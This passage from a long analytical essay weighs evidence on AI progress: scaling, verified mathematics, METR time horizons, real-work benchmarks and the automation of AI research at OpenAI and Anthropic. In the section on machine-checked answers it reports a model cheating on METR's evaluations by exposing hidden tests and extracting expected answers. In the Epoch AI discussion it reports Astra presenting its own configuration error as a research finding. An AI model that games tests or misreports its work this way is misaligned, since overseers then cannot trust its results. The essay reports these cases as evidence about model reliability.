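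Developers can also improve models by using better text instead of more text. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They used easy tests and tiny training runs, so the figures may be quite different for frontier models. Still, if developers keep getting better at choosing and cleaning text, forecasts based only on how much text exists will be too pessimistic.

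### Better algorithms

Improvements like these let a lab reach the same result with less compute, and researchers usually count them all as algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of prediction halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a chip becomes about 2.8 times as productive each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year and the figure of 3 times a year in *The Price of Progress*.

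Other estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an ability falls once some model has reached it. Later developers have an easier job because they know the goal is possible and can often learn from the leading model's answers. In September 2026, the start-up Magic wrote in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* that it had matched the pre-trained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

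Compute spending is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's most recent figures, in *Our latest work*. If training compute at OpenAI grew as fast as spending and nothing else changed, halving the reducible error would take about three and a half years. If algorithms also improved at the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would take less than two years.

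OpenAI plans to go from 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to about 20 in 2030, a tenfold increase. By the same arithmetic, using ten times the compute for training would cut the reducible error by about a third. Five years of algorithmic progress at the rate Epoch AI estimates would have the same effect as using about 180 times the compute, cutting the error by 60%. Newer chips do more per watt, so the added capacity will contribute more than this suggests, but algorithms could easily matter more.

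Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms. The 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra could do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, assuming each does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a reasonable figure for recent hardware.

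*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it hard to believe that each new generation needs a million times more of it. But a reply notes that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic attributes the leap in ability of its April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, to human research that it won't describe. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis, says more training compute probably helped too.

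Kaplan believes a lab could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need huge amounts for experiments. That is a good reason to buy chips, but a weaker reason to expect the lab with the most chips to stay ahead, because a competitor can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a data center. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

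### Whether compute is enough for AGI

There is strong evidence that more compute improves language models. It lowers prediction error, allows more reinforcement learning, and lets a model reason for longer. OpenAI's plan to reach AGI depends on the much stronger claim that these gains, if they continue, will produce a system that can do most valuable work.

Scaling laws can't establish that more compute will make language models more capable, because they predict a model's average error, not which abilities it will have. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scaling curve. An optimist can reply that unplanned abilities have kept appearing, and that the missing ones may appear next. Pachocki writes that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes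 from learning to predict. On that view, better prediction should eventually improve everything else.

But some of the sceptics' objections concern things that prediction error doesn't measure. Even a perfect predictor of text would lack continual learning unless developers added it, and more chips don't give developers a way to score good management or good taste.

A lab could test the stronger claim by choosing one of the missing abilities, such as learning over months of work, and training several models that differ only in compute. If the ability improved steadily with compute, the sceptics would have to explain why the improvement should stop. If it barely improved, OpenAI would need a new idea as well as more compute. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published this autumn don't isolate the effect of compute, because data and algorithms also changed from one model to the next.

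## Whether ability in code and mathematics carries over to other work

The models that OpenAI and Anthropic released this year improved most in mathematics and programming. OpenAI needs its models to be good at far more than that, because coding alone almost certainly can't pay for its plan, and its Charter's definition of AGI covers most valuable work. Mathematics and programming are a small part of that work.

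### Why it helps to have a machine check the answer

In reinforcement learning a model learns from the score it gets on each attempt, so a lab needs a way to produce millions of scores. In mathematics a program can produce them. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians used to recheck their proofs by hand, find a tiny error and start rebuilding. If they write the proof in Lean instead, a small program called the kernel checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Checking is also fast. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker took under 28 minutes to check the longest of this autumn's famous proofs.

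A checker is just as useful after training. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer, and a checker can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to find the two or three correct answers among the 300. A lab can therefore use more compute to raise its chance of success in mathematics, but this doesn't work for a task like choosing a new head of sales, which has no such checker.

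Software comes somewhere in between, because tests check only some of what a program does. Training that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it when it passes by cheating. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run in the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another, the model extracted source code containing the expected answer.

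Lean is harder to fool, but Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a series of bugs in proof checkers this year, and that some people feared an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. He has never seen an agent try this without being told to, but he still wrote a checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

Most office work can't be checked automatically the way a proof checker checks mathematics, or even the way tests check code. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is vague or slow to show, as when a scientist chooses a research direction (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Labs can use another model to grade such work against a list of criteria, but the trained model may learn to produce work that scores well without being good.

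### The mathematics of late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for numbers s greater than 1. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, where it equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann conjectured that these other points all have real part 1/2, which sets tight limits on how irregularly the primes are spread.

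The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid even if it proves the wrong theorem, so the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, checked both the proof's validity and the theorem it proved. According to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the library's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Five days after the release there was also a 76,000-line version, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). It is more than 200 times shorter, which weakens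 Marcus's complaint about inelegance.

In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result (GeekRadar, December 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched into the other without tearing, and smoothly if this can also be done without creasing. The conjecture was that every four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly.

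These successes were part of a wider pattern. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Counterexamples, which suit brute-force search, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade.

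*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. That can't fully describe a system that proves the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written a proof for it to stitch together. The proof may well combine known techniques in a new way, as most human mathematics does, but this puts no obvious limit on what a model can discover. The paper was about models without reinforcement learning or a proof checker, and its description may have been right for those.

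The results are much weaker evidence about work in which nobody has stated the problem precisely. Even between mathematics and programming, a model's ability in one doesn't exactly track its ability in the other. Lee splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gap is small, and both models are very good at both subjects.

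### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of progress outside pure mathematics is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR collects more than a hundred self-contained tasks that software can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
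2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another 8, the task counts as 4 hours long.
3. It runs the model six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports the length at 80%.

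If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

The constant k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and k is 0.9, the model has an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 8.6 hours, but a 99% chance only on tasks of about 15 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, so the 15-minute figure only illustrates how much the required success rate matters.

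GPT-5's time horizon, which measures the tasks a model can finish by how long they take a person, was 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, the example discussed in AXRP's episode *47* (2026), later reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR published its latest figures on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

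The error margins are wide at this length. In May METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive. The same was true in January, when METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates are all off by a factor of two, so is the horizon. But a factor of two is only 3.6 months of progress at the current pace, so the trend is more reliable than any single value.

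It is much less certain what the horizon means for other jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. METR also warns against this reading. It has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons for all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people grade the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

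OpenAI and Google have published figures from their own staff's work that suggest how large the drop may be. Naam (2026) compares these with what METR's chart would imply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The models succeeded 80% of the time on staff tasks that were about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's method were roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. These ratios are rough because Naam, an author and investor, had to adjust OpenAI's figure and derive the METR-based estimates from other test scores. Employees may also give the models the work they find hardest to specify. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, and only a very large error in the comparison could account for a gap of more than 30 times.

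### Tests of other kinds of work

METR's November report included a few tasks with no automatic score. In one, models designed tests of AI that METR's researchers might use, but the researchers didn't consider any of the designs good enough. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A year ago every model was "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him.

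Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. For its October round it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graded the work by the criteria it applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tested newer models in November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

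A model that passes no tasks can be much closer to passing than that result suggests, and still be of limited use. If a task has ten criteria and the model meets each one 82% of the time, independently, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. If it met each one 93% of the time, it would pass about half the time. The share of criteria met could therefore rise for years before a model passed a single task, and it might then pass several within months. Epoch AI had to drop one task, drawing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

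Automatic tests rarely catch mistakes of this kind. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. But Epoch AI's sample is small and comes from one research group, so it leaves out most occupations and nearly all work with customers.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, they judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good in about 71% of comparisons. The models get complete instructions and the necessary files, and submit one attempt, so the test doesn't measure how well they can find out what a client wants or revise their work afterwards.

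AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published in October 2025. It has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, many of them in design, video or 3D modeling, and evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 on 1.7%, although GPT-5 had matched or beaten professionals in roughly 40% of the GDPval comparisons. Some of the difference comes from the kind of project, and some from the standard, since a report can be better than a colleague's and still need corrections before anyone would pay for it. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. The index excludes projects that depend on talking to the client or working in a team. Both sets of scores are about a year old, so they don't show how well Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 would do.

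SemiAnalysis objects to choosing fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because many tasks aren't worth the price of a frontier model. Its own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where better models should be worth the most, including law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 first overall but call it bad at software engineering. GDPx is the better guide to what the labs can sell. But a test of whether AI is general should include the fields SemiAnalysis deliberately left out, such as government and real estate.

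ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing whether a model can handle something new, since players have to work out each game for themselves. OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra got this score with software that preserves its reasoning between moves, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison chart had no such help. ARC Prize measured 62.7% without that software, and even this score is hard to explain by memorization. But the games leave out much of ordinary work, such as persuading people.

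### Small errors in long tasks

By the Tower of Hanoi formula, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. That would be a disaster in most jobs if nobody could correct a mistake once it was made. People make mistakes constantly and fix most of them. If a model catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the formula becomes:

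chance of finishing n steps = (1 − error rate × (1 − c))^n

The table starts from an error rate of 1% per step.

| Correction | Errors left per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| The model catches half its errors | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| The model catches 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Majority vote of three independent attempts | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |

Voting works so well here because three independent attempts rarely go wrong at the same step. Real models' attempts are less independent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited attempts, it could have solved only about two-thirds of the tasks.

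To correct a mistake, a model also has to notice it. A coding agent can run tests, and a mathematics agent can check a proof in Lean. In the Epoch AI experiment, Astra had evidence of its mistake, because some runs had no answer, but it misread that evidence. A model can therefore be about equally accurate at each step in two fields but far more reliable over a long task in the field where it can check its work.

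A new test called ORGWorld gives some idea of how reliable models would be in an office, using simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow company rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20% (EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026)). If the days were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time. In a real office, a colleague would usually step in, though that would take time.

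### Learning on the job

METR's horizon measures roughly what someone could do on their first day, because the professionals it hires have never seen the project before. METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has spent years on the same code may need far less time. This may partly explain why models do so much worse on the tasks that OpenAI's employees assign, which depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

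In 2026, ARC Prize tested how memory affects Astra's performance by running the model in two harnesses. At low effort, Astra scored far higher when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, although its parameters were the same. Most of its apparent inability to learn the games was therefore a failure to remember what had already happened.

Feedback at work can be much slower than in a game. An accountant may learn in March that a decision made the previous June was wrong, and then has to recognize the same situation when it comes up in a different form. ORGWorld is closer to this, but a day is still short. To measure learning on the job, a researcher would have to compare an agent's performance on its first and hundredth days in the same position, and do the same for a new employee given the same hundred days of work.

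### More training, or a missing ability

People who accept all these results can still disagree about why models lag at other work. An optimist would say that labs have trained them less on it, and that they will catch up as labs build tasks and graders for more fields. A sceptic would say that the models lack a general ability to learn, so every field will need its own expensive training, and there will always be fields that labs haven't trained them for.

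Rising scores don't settle whether ability in code and mathematics carries over to other work, because people on both sides expect models to improve at whatever labs train them on. OpenAI says that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6, and takes about half as long. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Either improvement could come from broader ability or from more practice on similar tasks.

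The best evidence that ability in code and mathematics carries over to other work is ARC-AGI-3, whose games were new to the models, and Opus 5.5's progress at designing tests, which a lab would be unlikely to train for directly. The evidence against includes WeirdML, an unusual programming test on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, and Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

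Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, takes a position between them. He defines AGI as "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" done on a computer. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) argues that Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition but is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. He says its weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If he is right, they will also be harder to remove through training, because a lab has to describe a failure before it can penalize it.

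A lab could separate the two explanations by leaving some kinds of work out of training altogether. It would train one model on tasks from 10 fields and another on tasks from 40, using the same total compute, and test both on several fields that neither had practiced. It could then calculate:

transfer = improvement in unpracticed fields ÷ improvement in practiced fields

If training raised scores by 40 points in the practiced fields and 10 in the others, transfer would be 0.25. The optimist needs transfer well above zero. The optimist's case would be stronger if transfer were higher for the model trained on 40 fields, because each new field would then make the next one easier. If transfer stayed near zero for both models, the sceptic would be right, and labs would have to teach models one occupation at a time. Pre-training would complicate the experiment, since the models would already have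 read about every field.

The evidence so far points to some transfer, though much less than the results in mathematics alone would suggest. That could be enough to make money. The number of large occupations is limited, and a lab that trained models for the 50 most valuable ones could sell a great deal without producing a system that learns a new job as a person does. But it would have to pay for training tasks and expert graders in each field, and office work, the largest item in the illustrative $340 billion for 2030, would bring in revenue only as the lab completed the training for each field.

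## Whether AI systems can speed up AI research

AI labs have more reason to automate AI research than any other occupation. Much of the work is writing code and running experiments, which models already do well, and the labs employ the experts who could train and grade the models. If coding agents speed up AI research, a narrow tool that OpenAI sells to programmers also brings it closer to AGI by helping its own staff build the next model.

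In an early example, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). If better models find larger improvements, and those lead to still better models, the result would be the recursive self-improvement that Altman wants to limit.

### OpenAI's research intern

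In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI set itself deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level research assistant and 2028 for a "legitimate AI researcher" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Pachocki has said the two differ in how long they can work on their own, not in how clever they are, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026).

In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) published a more cautious plan in *Built for broad benefit*. They wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI may have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working with human researchers. OpenAI could meet that goal even if its systems never finish a project alone. Altman and Pachocki also expected research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

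OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared on 6 September that the company had reached the intern goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organization. The median researcher used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, or about $12,600 over 21 working days. That is some 15 times what He's company spent per developer on Claude Code in April.

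These figures measure how much researchers use agents, not how much the agents contribute. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but researchers had more chips to run them on. The most useful evidence is how often agents complete tasks. Their success rates rose between January and July, though people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, a research lead said that the models now complete more than a third of day-long research tasks without help (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

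That is a fair description of an intern, since interns need supervision. But OpenAI wrote the definition, and an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. The claim is also weak evidence about whether OpenAI will have its AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says that system could set its own research questions. An agent working alone for months would repeatedly have to decide what to try next, but high-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

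### Anthropic's dependence on "closing the loop"

Anthropic has told investors that it depends on automating research, or "closing the loop", which means using each AI model to build the next with less and less human work. According to Mowshowitz's paraphrase of the company's prospectus, this is the core of the business plan, and Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Companies list every serious risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean Anthropic expects to fail.

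If the claim is right, it weakens the case that the AI industry can remain profitable by selling narrower tools. A lab that only sold good coding assistants would fall behind one that also used its assistants to do research, and it could lose its customers, who switch quickly.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company's safety policy sets two conditions for meeting that threshold. Its models' abilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. Automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

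### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

METR had the best access of any outsider. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, hiring and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how uncertain it is:

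| What METR estimated | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

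Progress also sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which people invented, so a faster pace doesn't prove that AI caused the speed-up. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

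Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a single jump with Mythos could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models. The continuing acceleration appears only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but one member of the team received a job offer from the company during or before the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contributions.

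Anthropic's statements have been less clear than METR's. In August, the public version of an Anthropic document said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

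Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates for their own work. Cotra cites informal reports of a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. Such reports have been unreliable in the past. When Anthropic published a fourfold estimate for Mythos, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what question the employees had answered and how long they had spent on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample and framing, and because earlier research, including the developer trials, had shown that people judge such gains poorly.

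### Why doubling progress takes much more than double the labor

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, argues that a gain of about tenfold for researchers is nevertheless plausible. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the progress, doubling the total without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve three times as fast (1 + 1 = 2 becomes 1 + 3 = 4). If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
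2. Finding better algorithms takes chips for experiments as well as researchers' time. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so doubling it takes 4 times the labor and tripling it takes 9 times.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first. After months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes more labor still, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

The result is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but this agreement only weakly supports either number, because the staff's estimate is informal and hers depends heavily on the second step's assumption about chips. The required gain is also smaller if AI caused only part of the acceleration.

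### The bottleneck calculation

A tenfold gain is hard to reach while people still do part of the work at the old speed. The formula for a programming team also applies to a research lab. If AI makes 40% of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/10) = 1 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 1.56

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if that share is 10 times faster | Overall speedup if it takes no time |
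|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

AI would have to take over at least 90% of researchers' work to make them ten times as fast, even if it did that work instantly. OpenAI's data suggest that its agents are well short of this, since people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

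The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from how much code a lab produces. A comment on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, describes a case where a researcher spent half their time on work other than coding, none of which could be skipped. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of useful code. If a lab produces many times more code than before, either AI has also sped up the other work or some of the extra code isn't worth much.

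But the share of work that only people can do isn't fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical paper, models better AI as both getting more research out of each chip and shrinking the share of tasks that need a human. In the table, raising AI's share of the work from 40% to 60% increases the speedup from 1.56 to only 2.2, while raising it from 80% to 95% nearly doubles the speedup. Progress could therefore look modest for years and then accelerate sharply as AI takes over the last human tasks, or stay modest if those tasks prove hard to automate.

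### Whether a shortage of chips would limit the gain

Even a lab with unlimited automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Whether this caps the speed-up depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and labs respond by using 2% more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better or smaller experiments. Below 1, they are complements, like truck drivers and trucks, and at zero a lab gains nothing from extra researchers without extra chips.

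Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured computing in raw calculations, and −0.10 when they measured it by how many experiments near the size of a leading model a lab could run. An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but the −0.10 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

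The two answers differ because the price of computing relative to wages fell by one measure and rose by the other. Over the decade, labs spent a growing share of their money on computing. A single calculation became much cheaper relative to wages, so it looks as if labs were switching to the cheaper input, as one would expect if computing and researchers were substitutes. But the leading models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to wages. By this measure, the share spent on computing grew even as its price rose, as one would expect if researchers couldn't do without experiments.

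Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 drops to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices.

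The difference matters a lot. The table shows how much faster research would go if a lab had many times more research labor but the same number of chips, assuming labor and chips have equal weight at the start.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times faster | 35 times faster |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 3.2 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 times faster |
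| 0 | No faster | No faster |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double the speed of research. Cotra reasons that doubling the pace of Anthropic's overall progress would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If AI has achieved this, either the elasticity is above 0.5 or Anthropic has also given its researchers many more chips for experiments. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

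In Whitfill and Wu's model, unlimited acceleration requires both a high elasticity and research productivity that rises faster than new ideas become harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists possible shortages, including of data, chips for training the finished model and chips for running the automated researchers.

OpenAI expects compute to become more of a constraint as other bottlenecks ease. In August it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and their share of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips.

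The dispute affects how much OpenAI's data centers are worth to investors. If chips and researchers are complements, an explosion in AI research is less likely, but the data centers would give OpenAI a lasting advantage. If they are substitutes, research could speed up rapidly without 30 gigawatts of data centers, and a lab with better automated researchers could overtake one with more chips.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

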